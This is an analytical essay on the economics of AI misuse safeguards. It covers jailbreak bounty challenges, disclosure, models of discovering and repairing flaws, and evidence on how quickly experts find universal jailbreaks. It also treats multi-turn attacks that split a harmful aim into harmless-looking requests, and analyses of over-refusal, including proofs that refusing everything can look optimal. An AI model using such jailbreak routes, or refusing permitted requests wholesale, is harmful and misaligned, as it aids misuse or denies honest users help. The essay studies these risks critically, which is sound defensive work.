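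Anthropic has run large tests of this kind on its filters. In a test of the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

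Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2026 that they had tested the newer classifiers for more than 1,700 hours. No approach produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

These tests show that rewards can attract a lot of honest effort, and participants in the public test found a serious flaw that Anthropic could then study. But after 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 1,000 hours, if every hour is equally likely to produce one. At that rate, a thousand attackers who each spent ten hours would find about ten. The tests also don't show whether publishing more about the filters would have helped, because Anthropic didn't compare people who had different amounts of information.

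OpenAI's tests of Astra give only weak evidence on whether publication helps honest researchers find flaws. The internal testers had more success than the outside companies, but they had more computing power as well as fuller access, so their success may not be due to access alone.

The model probably fits AI safeguards least well when it comes to repair. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines in ordinary software, but a developer may have to retrain a filter, and the new version may have different gaps. Publishing a flaw does more harm the longer the flaw remains unfixed. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI should follow the norms of biosecurity instead of computer security, because biological vulnerabilities are also hard to fix.

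Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer about a flaw privately and publish it after allowing time for a repair. Hall and colleagues consider a similar process critical for AI, but they think it is hard to decide whom to tell. If a model reveals private training data, for example, the developer, the owner of the data and the people described in it all have interests that may conflict. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed when the details become public.

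### Examining a safeguard and predicting what it will do

Park and Park's result concerns only letting people examine a safeguard, which is different from telling attackers what it will do in a given case. A developer can let outside researchers inspect its account-review procedure, including the instructions to staff and how it randomly selects accounts, without revealing which accounts were selected this month. Researchers could then find out whether reviewers miss obvious misuse.

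The distinction is harder to maintain for a filter. If a developer publishes a working copy, researchers can test it thoroughly, but anyone else can also check in advance whether it would block a request. Hall and colleagues describe a related problem with the measures that AI systems use to make decisions. Once people know a measure, they may adapt to it until it no longer measures what it should. Hall and colleagues know of no close parallel in computer security, where knowing how a good system works does not make it less useful. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives a developer good reason to build a filter that would still work if published, but weaker reason to publish it.

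A developer could instead give full access to researchers it has vetted. Park and Park assume that examining a system has the same cost for good and bad searchers. Suppose the cost of examining the closed system is still 2 for a bad searcher but zero for a good one. A good searcher will then choose the closed system for any improvement in the chance of winning, while a bad one still needs an improvement of more than 0.2. In the two-person example, good searchers choose the closed system 62.5% of the time and bad ones never do. A good searcher finds the closed system's flaw 75% of the time, and otherwise nobody finds it.

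This is the same advantage that testers have in Anderson's model when their access is better than the attackers'. The advantage depends on vetting, since an attacker who gets in by posing as a researcher can search just as freely. It also depends on inviting enough people. If the developer admits only a few researchers who all think alike, outsiders may still find flaws that those researchers would not look for.

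## How much should a developer spend on finding and repairing flaws?

Outside researchers reduce misuse only if the developer acts on what they find. A developer can pay for more searching, through staff testers, automated tests or bug bounties, or for faster repairs. Majumdar and Chavan calculate how much a developer should spend on each when attackers see that spending and respond to it.

Economists had studied parts of this question before. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb treated security spending as a trade-off between its cost and the losses it prevents. In 2024, Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who responds. Majumdar and Chavan separate spending on finding a flaw before an attacker does from spending on repairing it once an attacker is using it.

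### A race to find one flaw

The model concerns a single flaw that neither side has found yet. The developer finds it at rate *m* per month, which would take 1/*m* months on average if nobody else were looking. The attacker chooses an amount of effort, *a*, and finds the flaw at rate *ra*, where *r* measures how productive each unit of effort is. The attacker finds it first with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*).

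If the developer wins, it repairs the flaw and the race ends without harm. If the attacker wins, it uses the flaw until the developer repairs it, which takes 1/*μ* months on average. The attacker gains *v* for each month of use and pays *c* in advance for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

A little more effort raises the first term at the rate *vrm*/(*μ*(*ra* + *m*)²) and costs *c*. The benefit shrinks as effort grows, so the attacker does best where the two are equal. This gives (*ra* + *m*)² = *vrm*/(*cμ*), or

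*a* = (√(*vrm*/(*cμ*)) − *m*)/*r*.

When this is zero or negative, the attacker does best not to search at all. That happens when *mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*, the condition for deterrence. The developer can meet it by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. An attacker who could use another company's model instead would probably give up sooner.

Suppose *v* = 4 and *r* = *c* = 1, so that *mμ* must be at least 4.

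| Discovery rate *m* | Repair rate *μ* | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise | Expected months of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either rate lowers the chance of compromise to 29%. Doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each compromise, so it does more to reduce the total time the attacker can use the flaw.

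Falling slightly short of the deterrence condition does little damage in the race. With *μ* = 1 and *m* = 3.9, the chance of compromise is only 1.3%. In the account-review game, by contrast, a review rate just below the threshold led every attacker to make an attempt. The results differ because the attacker in the race chooses how hard to search, and searches only a little when the weakness is small.

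### How the attacker pays and gains

Finding flaws quickly deters the attacker in this model because the attacker pays for the whole search in advance. If it instead paid as it searched and stopped when the developer found the flaw, its payoff would be *a*(*vr*/*μ* − *c*)/(*ra* + *m*), which is positive at any level of effort if *μ* is below *vr*/*c*. Faster discovery by the developer would reduce this payoff but never to zero, so only fast repair could deter the attacker. Someone who buys a jailbreaking tool or a batch of accounts does pay in advance, but someone who only types prompts can stop at any time, so the model probably overstates how much the developer's testing would discourage them.

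Fast repair deters only attackers whose gains build up over time. A fraudster might get everything they want from a single answer. If that answer is worth 4 as soon as the jailbreak works, the repair rate doesn't affect the fraudster's payoff, and the developer needs *m* to be at least 4 to deter them, however quickly it repairs flaws.

### When better defence makes attackers try harder

With the repair rate held at 1, the attacker's effort first rises and then falls as the developer gets better at finding flaws:

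| Discovery rate *m* | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

An attacker can win with little effort against a developer that rarely finds flaws. As the developer finds flaws faster, the attacker benefits from working harder to stay ahead, until extra effort improves its chances too little to be worthwhile. The attacker's effort peaks when the developer finds flaws at a quarter of the rate needed to deter an attack.

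The chance of compromise keeps falling as the developer spends more on testing, even while attackers increase their effort. A developer that expands its testing and then sees attackers working harder therefore shouldn't conclude that the money was wasted.

### Three levels of spending

To find the best budget, hold the repair rate fixed. Let *M* = *vr*/(*cμ*) be the discovery rate that deters the attacker, *A* the developer's average loss from a compromise, and *κ* the cost of raising the discovery rate by 1. The developer already has a baseline rate *m*₀, and it chooses *m* to minimise

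*κ*(*m* − *m*₀) + *A*(1 − √(*m*/*M*)).

Raising *m* slightly lowers the expected loss at the rate *A*/(2√(*Mm*)), which takes the attacker's response into account. Setting this equal to *κ* gives *m* = *A*²/(4*κ*²*M*). The best budget then falls into one of three ranges, shown here for *M* = *A* = 4 and a baseline of 0.04:

- Full deterrence. If *κ* is at most *A*/(2*M*), here 0.5, the developer raises its discovery rate to *M* and the attacker gives up.
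- Partial protection. If *κ* is between 0.5 and 5, the developer pays for some extra discovery, but the attacker keeps searching. At *κ* = 1, for example, the best rate is 1 and the chance of compromise is 50%.
- No extra spending. If *κ* is at least *A*/(2√(*Mm*₀)), here 5, the developer keeps its baseline and accepts the risk.

Deterrence can therefore be possible but not worth its cost. If *L* is the developer's loss per month of compromise, full deterrence is worthwhile only when *κ* ≤ *Lc*/(2*vr*). It is easier to justify when misuse does more damage, and harder when attacks become cheaper or more rewarding.

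*L* covers only the losses the developer counts, which may be much smaller than the harm to the public. Suppose *κ* = 2 and a compromise causes the developer a loss of 4 but does total harm of 40. The developer's best discovery rate is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of compromise. If the developer had to bear the full 40, it would spend enough to deter the attacker completely.

### If attackers can't see the spending

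Majumdar and Chavan solve the race only for attackers who see the developer's spending. The calculation below, which is not theirs, solves the same race as a simultaneous-move game, again with *μ* = *r* = 1.

A developer whose spending is secret can't influence the attacker's effort, so it takes that effort as given. It raises *m* until the direct benefit, *Aa*/(*a* + *m*)², equals *κ*. The attacker's best response to the discovery rate it expects satisfies (*a* + *m*)² = *Mm*, as before. Together these give *a* = *κMm*/*A*, and then

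*m* = *A*²*M*/(*κM* + *A*)².

With *M* = *A* = 4, the best discovery rates and the developer's losses are as follows. The losses combine spending with expected harm. For simplicity, spending includes the developer's small baseline, which adds the same amount in both games.

| Cost of discovery *κ* | Best rate if seen | Loss | Best rate if unseen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 2.22 |
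| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 0.44 | 3.56 |

Letting the attacker see the developer's spending can raise or lower the amount the developer should spend. At *κ* = 0.5, the unseen rate of 1.78 is above 1, where the attacker's effort peaks. A visible increase makes the attacker search less, which gives the developer an extra reason to spend. At *κ* = 2, the unseen rate is below the peak, and a visible increase would make the attacker search harder. The developer does better to cut its spending openly, which lowers the attacker's effort from 0.89 to 0.75.

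If attackers can see how much a developer spends on defence, the developer's best level of spending is therefore higher when more defence lowers the attacker's effort, and lower when more defence raises it. The effect changes direction at *κ* = *A*/*M*, where each side would win half the time if spending were hidden. A developer that would usually win with hidden spending should spend more when attackers can see it, and one that would usually lose should spend less.

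That advice serves the developer, but it may leave people outside the company worse off if they bear some of the harm. At *κ* = 2, the developer spends 0.39 less on testing when attackers can see its budget, and the chance of compromise rises from 67% to 75%.

In these examples, visibility changes the best rate by much more than it changes the developer's loss. But a developer can still lose a good deal by misjudging whether attackers can see its spending. Suppose it spends enough for deterrence at *κ* = 0.5, but attackers can't see this and search as hard as they would against a rate of 1.78. It loses 2.73, compared with 2.22 if it had chosen 1.78. If it instead chooses 1.78 when attackers can see the rate, it loses 2.22 rather than 2. A budget large enough to deter attackers is therefore worth publicising in a form they will believe.

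### Finding flaws or repairing them faster

A developer that can improve both rates should compare what each improvement costs. Let *η* be the cost of raising the repair rate by 1. Since deterrence depends on the product *mμ*, the cheapest way to reach a required product *θ* is usually to raise both rates, with *m* = √(*ηθ*/*κ*) and *μ* = *θ*/*m*. If both rates start at 1, *κ* = 0.6, *η* = 1.2 and *θ* = 4, the developer should raise *m* to 2.83 and *μ* to 1.41, which costs 1.59, compared with 1.80 for improving discovery alone.

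When attacks are cheap, spending on repair can be better than spending on discovery. Majumdar and Chavan keep the same prices, set the developer's loss at 8 per month of compromise, and cut the attacker's cost per unit of effort from 1 to 0.125. Deterrence would then require a product of 32, which is too expensive to be worth it. The developer does best to spend nothing extra on discovery and raise its repair rate to 2.40, so attackers still get in often but are removed sooner. Its total loss is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could improve only discovery.

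The benefit of faster repair may not show up in a count of successful attacks. Suppose *κ* = 1.5, attacks again cost 1, and the price of repair falls from 4 to 2. The developer's best response is to repair faster and search for flaws a little less. The chance of compromise stays at one in three, but the expected time compromised falls from 0.29 months to 0.20 months.

Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers to illustrate the model, not to match data on real attacks. The model also covers only one flaw at a time. An attacker who loses the race for one jailbreak can look for another, so the developer needs to know whether continued testing will eventually leave no flaws to find.

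### Can testing find every flaw?

Majumdar and Chavan prove that it can, under three assumptions:

- Every flaw is discoverable. In each round of testing, any unrepaired flaw has at least some fixed chance *ε* of being found, whatever has happened before.
- Repairs work. Once the developer learns of a flaw, it has repaired it by the next round.
- Repairs last. Later updates never undo earlier ones.

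Each flaw survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*. If there are *N* flaws, the chance that any of them survives is at most the sum of these probabilities, *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*, which shrinks to zero as *t* grows. The developer therefore eventually repairs every flaw with probability 1.

Complete protection can take a long time to reach. With 1,000 flaws, a 1% chance of finding each one on any day, and daily repairs, the formula guarantees a 95% chance of complete protection only after 986 days. With 10,000 flaws, the wait rises only to 1,215 days, but halving the chance of finding each flaw roughly doubles it. Making hard flaws easier to find is therefore more important than reducing the number of flaws.

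Repairs that cover whole families of jailbreaks save a great deal of time. Suppose each round tests one of 1,000 possible attacks, chosen at random. If each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, finding them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and one repair stops a whole family, the average falls to about 72 rounds.

The assumptions are hard to meet. If testers write only in English, they cannot find a jailbreak that works only in another language. A developer that cuts its testing too fast can also leave flaws in place forever. If the chance of finding a flaw in round *t* is 1/*t* from the second round on, somebody eventually finds it, but if the chance is 1/*t*², the flaw has a 50% chance of never being found. When the developer learns of a flaw from an actual attack, repairing it can prevent a repeat but not the original harm.

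Repairs that sometimes fail only slow the process down, as long as failed attempts don't undo earlier protection. If half of all repairs work, the chance of removing a flaw in any round is half what it would be if every repair worked. But a developer also has to know which repairs worked. A jailbreak that still succeeds one time in five after a repair would fail a single retest 80% of the time, and ten in a row about 11% of the time.

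Majumdar and Chavan suggest checking that repairs last by keeping a growing list of known attacks that each new filter must block, and a list of harmless requests that it must allow. The harmless requests prevent a developer from passing the test by blocking everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar practice of retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Neither check covers new variations on an old attack unless testers add them.

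### Why growing systems weaken the guarantee

The theorem assumes a fixed set of flaws, but developers keep adding to what their models can do. Longer conversations allow attacks that would not fit in shorter ones, and the ability to use tools or read outside documents allows others. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the developer still repairs each flaw eventually but may never reach a point where all of them are repaired.

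For example, suppose new features add one flaw a day, and the developer has a 1% chance each day of finding and repairing any given flaw. A flaw then lasts about 100 days on average, so about 100 flaws are open at any time, and an attacker needs only one. The developer can lower that number by testing more or by adding features more slowly, but it can't expect to ever finish testing.

Majumdar and Chavan cite a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can block every possible attack on an AI system. A developer that keeps updating its guardrails can block any particular attack, but it may still be exposed to some other attack on any given day.

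### How a safety case treats attackers

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could decide how much protection is enough without solving a game. The developer could build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is below a chosen level. The developer first measures how long testers need to get harmful requests past the safeguards, then uses these times in an "uplift model" to estimate how much the AI model adds to the harm that would happen anyway.

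The uplift model combines two estimates from experts: how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time invested, and how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards add to the time needed for any given chance of success. Suppose 50 people a year attempt some serious harm, and anyone who works for long enough has a 10% chance of success:

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes a year |
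|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 150 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Model with safeguards | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, safeguards that add 40 days of work cut the expected successes from 2 to 0.5 a year. Without the model, 0.1 successes a year would still happen, so the protected model adds 0.4. The developer would multiply that 0.4 by the harm from each success and compare the result with its limit.

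In this model, attackers respond to safeguards only by giving up when they run out of patience. The number of attempts each year and the time people are willing to spend are both fixed. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all the assumptions cautious, for example by assuming a high number of attempts.

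In the race model, a developer who assumes that the attacker's effort is fixed can overestimate a weak defence and underestimate a strong one. When the developer raises *m* from 0.25 to 1, a forecast that holds the attacker's effort at 0.75 gives a 43% chance of compromise, but the attacker works harder and the true figure is 50%. When the developer raises *m* from 1 to 4, the same kind of forecast gives 20%, but the attacker gives up and the true figure is zero.

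The safety case does more to allow for changes after release. Testers keep searching for flaws, including on social media and black markets, for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve its safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to reach the limit, so a month is enough time to respond.

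That simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. If news of it attracted new attackers, the risk would rise faster and the developer would have less time. The three-month figure also depends on the kind of harm, since the simulation concerns projects that take a long time. Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of harms that an attacker could cause within days.

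### How long it takes experts to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives some evidence of how hard attackers have to work. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got past the first system's protection against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to find one for the second. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

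In the race model, the deterrence level *vr*/*c* is proportional to the productivity of the attacker's search. If productivity really fell to a fortieth, a level of 4 would fall to 0.1, and a developer with *m* = *μ* = 1 would deter attackers easily. But the 10-minute test measured how long the experts took to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public, while the 7-hour test measured how long they took to invent a new one. If somebody published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might again need only minutes until the developer repaired the flaw. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the second developer had closed the publicly known gaps that the testers could have used, but weaker evidence about how long its protection would last.

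Seven hours is also not much for a determined attacker. At $200 an hour, for instance, an expert's time would cost $1,400, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. But even ten times as long would be 70 hours, or about two working weeks, which is roughly the minimum that Clymer and colleagues count as a serious attempt.

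The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the time needed to find them varied widely. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available methods. Safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, and models with downloadable weights were particularly hard to protect. More capable models were not clearly better protected. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing defences, which suggests that spending makes a difference.

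In a more recent test, in 2026, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks with many steps. Six hours is close to the seven hours for biology, but the two tests covered different safeguards and can't show a trend.

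Automation may make such searches cheaper. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can automate their searches too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company used automated testing to find universal jailbreaks and improve its safeguards for GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If automation lowers both sides' costs by the same factor, and the stakes and the repair rate stay the same, the developer needs to find flaws faster by that factor to deter attackers, but can do so on the same budget.

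There is less independent evidence about repairs. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the GPT-5.5 test, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six hours therefore show how long it took to break the safeguards once, but not whether the repairs made the next jailbreak harder to find.

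## How do published rules affect honest users as well as attackers?

The model of the race to find and repair flaws included only a developer and an attacker. But most people who encounter a safeguard are honest users, and leaving them out of a model can make an absurd policy look best. Such a model also can't show what honest users would do if they knew the rules.

### Why refusing everything can look best

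*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which an attacker splits a harmful aim into requests that each look harmless. At each turn, the model answers or refuses. The developer's payoff is −1 if the conversation as a whole causes harm and 0 otherwise. The paper assumes that a conversation never causes harm if the model refuses every request.

Their Proposition 6.1, from October 2026, is that refusing every request is then an optimal policy. The proof is that constant refusal gives the developer 0 against every attacker, and no payoff in the game is higher than 0. Constant refusal is also a Nash equilibrium, since an attacker who is always refused gets 0 whatever they do and has no reason to change.

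Some developers train models by self-play, in which one copy of a model attacks and another defends. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025) proves that if such a game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The game is zero-sum, and a plain refusal earns the defender a reward of 0.

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026) showed that this guarantee covers safety but not usefulness. Suppose a good answer to an honest request earns 1, an answer to a harmful request earns −1, and a refusal earns 0. Against an attacker who sends only harmful requests, a defender that always refuses gets 0, and so does an ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others well. Both are equilibrium strategies, and the payoffs don't favour the ideal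 one.

In that earlier game, always refusing is an equilibrium only if the attacker sends prompts to which no answer earns a positive reward. The October proposition does not need this condition, because no answer in its game can earn more than 0. It also extends the result to conversations with many turns.

### Maximising help within a safety limit

To fix this, La Malfa and colleagues propose considering only policies that never allow harm, and choosing the one whose worst-served honest users get the most help. Refusing every request still meets the safety limit, but it gives no help, so any safe policy that helps all honest users beats it.

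Their solution relies on what they call a watchman, a running record of the conversation that the model consults before each answer. The model refuses when the record shows that an answer could lead to harm, and otherwise gives the most helpful answer. They prove that this is the best policy within the limit, under several assumptions besides the harmlessness of refusals:

- The record never confuses a point where answering is safe with one where it isn't.
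- Honest users never need an answer at a point where answering could lead to harm.
- Honest users' requests are fixed in advance, and the help they get is the sum of the help at each turn.
- Whenever the record shows danger in an honest conversation, some attacker could reach the same point, and any answer there would cause harm.

The assumption about what honest users need rules out the hardest cases. In these cases, a biologist and an attacker might send exactly the same requests, and the same answer might help one develop a vaccine and the other cause harm. Fixing the requests in advance also rules out rewording a request after a refusal.

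If a filter misses a dangerous turn at most 0.5% of the time, the chance of harm in a 20-turn conversation is at most 20 × 0.5% = 10%, and this limit rises with each further turn. Conversation length doesn't have the same effect on false refusals. If the filter wrongly refuses at most 2% of the turns where honest users need an answer, they still get at least 98% of the help that a perfect filter would allow, however long the conversation is. Longer conversations therefore require a lower rate of missed attacks to keep the same limit on harm, which may mean accepting more false refusals.

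A developer can also refuse harmless conversations because it doesn't know which ones are dangerous. Suppose there are 20 topics, and exactly one combination of three is harmful. The developer can test ten conversations, each covering at most six topics. It must then have a 95% chance of blocking the harmful combination, whichever of the 1,140 possibilities it is. A bound in *Reflections and Fragments* implies that, averaged over the possibilities, the harmless combinations the developer refuses will make up at least about 60% of all combinations. More informative tests would reduce this figure.

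### Choosing a threshold without knowing who is asking

Developers usually accept some risk of harm, so they have to weigh missed attacks against false refusals without knowing who sent each request. Refusing requests at a lower level of suspicion blocks more attackers but also more honest users.

As an illustration, suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker. A harmful answer does harm worth 100, and refusing an honest user loses 1. A lenient threshold blocks 80% of attackers' requests and 0.2% of honest ones. A strict threshold blocks 95% and 2%. The losses per 1,000 requests are:

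| Policy | Harm from attackers | Loss from false refusals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lenient threshold | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Strict threshold | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 999 | 999 |

When false refusals are counted, the lenient threshold is best. Moving to the strict one stops another 0.15 attacks per 1,000 requests but turns away another 18 honest users. That is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is at least 120 times as bad as one false refusal. Since this is surely true of help with a biological weapon and surely false of a rude poem, a developer has good reason to use different thresholds for different subjects.

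Attackers are so rare that most blocked requests come from honest users under either threshold. Attackers send about 29% of the requests that the lenient threshold blocks and under 5% of those that the strict one blocks. Blocking can still be right, because with these losses the developer should block any request that has more than about a 1% chance of coming from an attacker.

The calculation assumes that attackers behave the same way under both thresholds. The strict threshold would be better if it were public and deterred more than about 60% of attackers, while the lenient one deterred none.

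Tests by La Malfa and colleagues give an idea of how unfavourable the exchange can be. They trained defenders by self-play and measured both kinds of mistake on a set of test prompts called WildJailbreak:

| Model | Attacks that succeed: before, after | Honest prompts refused: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 15.4%, 7.3% | 1.4%, 6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 42.1%, 36.2% | 0.1%, 10.6% |

If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, Gemma's extra training would turn away roughly 1,800 honest users for each attack it stopped. The test prompts aren't a sample of ordinary traffic, so the real ratio could be very different. The effect on honest users also varied between tests. On prompts like those used in training, Qwen's refusals of honest requests rose only from 0% to 0.3%, while successful attacks fell from 17% to 7.7%.

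### Answering, refusing or redirecting

A model can also redirect a user to a safer version of a request. Han and Zhu's *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* includes this option in a game between an attacker who writes prompts and a defender that accepts, refuses or redirects them. The defender leads in each round, because the attacker sees the defender's response before writing the next prompt. A conversation ends in a safe interaction, a block or a jailbreak. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, while the other two endings give both 0.

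Redirecting an attacker to a safer answer avoids an immediate jailbreak, but it keeps the conversation going, and the attacker may be able to build the next prompt on that answer. A defender should therefore judge a redirection by where it could lead several turns later.

In a game with only attackers, the defender loses nothing by blocking a request, so refusing is always at least as good as redirecting. Redirecting can be better once the game includes honest users. Suppose an honest user loses 1 if refused but only 0.4 if redirected, because they get part of what they wanted. Suppose also that 30% of redirected attackers eventually get an answer that does harm of 100. Redirecting is then better if fewer than about 2% of the people the defender must refuse or redirect are attackers.

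Working out the best response to every possible conversation is impractical, so Han and Zhu define a local equilibrium. In a local equilibrium, the current prompt does not produce a jailbreak, and the average success rate of similar prompts is below a small tolerance. They use the term "fragile safety" for a case where the system blocks a prompt but 60% of its close variations succeed. If only 2% succeed, the attacker has little to gain from small changes, and the system is close to a local equilibrium.

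The local equilibrium doesn't rule out success with a very different prompt. It also averages the success rate over nearby prompts, so if one in 100 works, the average is 1%, but a patient attacker who tries all 100 gets through. A system that refuses everything, including honest users' requests, would also meet the definition.

Han and Zhu tested a defence that blocks prompts close in meaning to known or simulated jailbreaks. Against the stronger of two automated attackers, it cut the number of jailbreaks from 79.0 to 39.4 in 200 rounds on DeepSeek-V3, but only from 33.8 to 27.2 in 100 rounds on Llama-3.1-70B. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the tests covered four models.

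The researchers counted blocks only during attacks and never measured how often the defence refused honest users, so the small number of blocks doesn't support their inference that the defence leaves ordinary use largely unharmed. A chemistry student's question could easily be close in meaning to a jailbreak about the same chemical.

### When people adapt to a published rule

Honest users also change what they do when they know a rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues, models this as a Stackelberg game. An institution, such as a bank, commits to a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees the rule and can change how they appear to the institution, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to them and rejection −1, so they will turn a rejection into an acceptance if the change costs less than 2. The institution wants the decisions it makes after people adapt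 to match what they deserve.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study what happens when the bank hides its rule and people have to guess it from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. A positive price means secrecy makes the bank less accurate. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), they were the first to show that the price can be positive.

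In a simple example that is not from the paper, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those above 5 will repay a loan. The loan is worth 2 to each applicant, and each point they add to their apparent score costs them 1, so nobody will add 2 or more points. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 7, everyone between 5 and 7 raises their score to 7, while those below 5 don't bother, so the bank lends to everyone who will repay and to nobody else.

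Now suppose the bank hides its cut-off of 7 and people think it is 6.9. Applicants between 5 and 6.9 raise their scores to 6.9, those between 6.9 and 7 do nothing, and the bank rejects them all. An error of only 0.1 in the guess leads the bank to wrongly reject a fifth of the population.

| True cut-off | What people believe | Errors if hidden | Errors if published | Price of opacity (percentage points) |
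|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.9 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 20% | −20 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 19% | 20% | −1 |

The cut-off of 7 accounts for people's efforts to raise their scores, so hiding it can only hurt. With the cut-off of 5, which doesn't account for those efforts, secrecy can make up for the omission if people guess too low, but the bank can't rely on this because it doesn't know what they will guess.

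Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision changes because of the wrong guess the "enlargement set". They prove that a hidden rule rejects everyone in this set, though the same rule would accept them if it were public. They also prove that the price of opacity is positive if the set is large enough. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

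### Biologists and misuse filters

The comparison with a misuse filter holds best for honest users whose work looks suspicious. A biologist whose request is refused can reword it, explain its purpose or apply for vetted access. Each takes effort, and the biologist can't judge whether it is worthwhile without knowing roughly what the developer wants. If the criteria are hidden, a qualified applicant may be rejected for sending proof of employment when the developer wanted proof of a laboratory's safety approval. A researcher at a large institute can ask colleagues who have already applied, but an independent researcher may have nobody to ask.

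The price of opacity counts all errors equally, which is reasonable for ordinary loans, but a missed attack can be far worse than a false refusal. In the threshold illustration, suppose publishing what the strict filter blocks lets every wrongly refused user reword their request, at a loss of 0.2 instead of 1. The loss from false refusals then falls from 20 to 4. Attackers can reword their requests too, so publication reduces the total loss only if the filter still catches more than 79% of them, compared with 95% before. Whether it would depends on the particular filter and can't be inferred from the loan experiments.

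The bank's cut-off of 7 also works only because deserving applicants start closer to it than undeserving ones. A biologist has no similar advantage over an attacker who copies the biologist's wording, so there may be no threshold on the text of requests that stays accurate once everyone knows it. Vetted access restores some of that advantage, since a biologist can prove a link to a real laboratory far more easily than an attacker can fake one. Publishing the conditions for vetted access is therefore less risky for a developer than publishing the wording that gets past its filter.

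## What changes when attackers can turn to another model?

An attacker who can't get past one developer's safeguards may turn to another developer's model, a move called displacement. The first developer benefits whether the attacker gives up or moves on, but the public benefits only if the attacker gives up or does less harm elsewhere.

### When attackers can compare models

Suppose many developers offer equally capable models. An attacker gains 5 from a successful misuse, but loses 8 in effort and risk by getting past a strong safeguard, or 2 by getting past a weak one.

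If attackers can see which safeguards are strong, they choose a weakly protected model and gain 3. As long as one such model remains, a developer that strengthens its own safeguard diverts attackers to weaker models without reducing their number.

If attackers can't tell the models apart and 60% are strong, an attempt on a randomly chosen model costs 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 on average. That is more than 5, so nobody tries. The strong developers therefore protect the weak ones too, whereas secrecy by a single developer protects only that developer.

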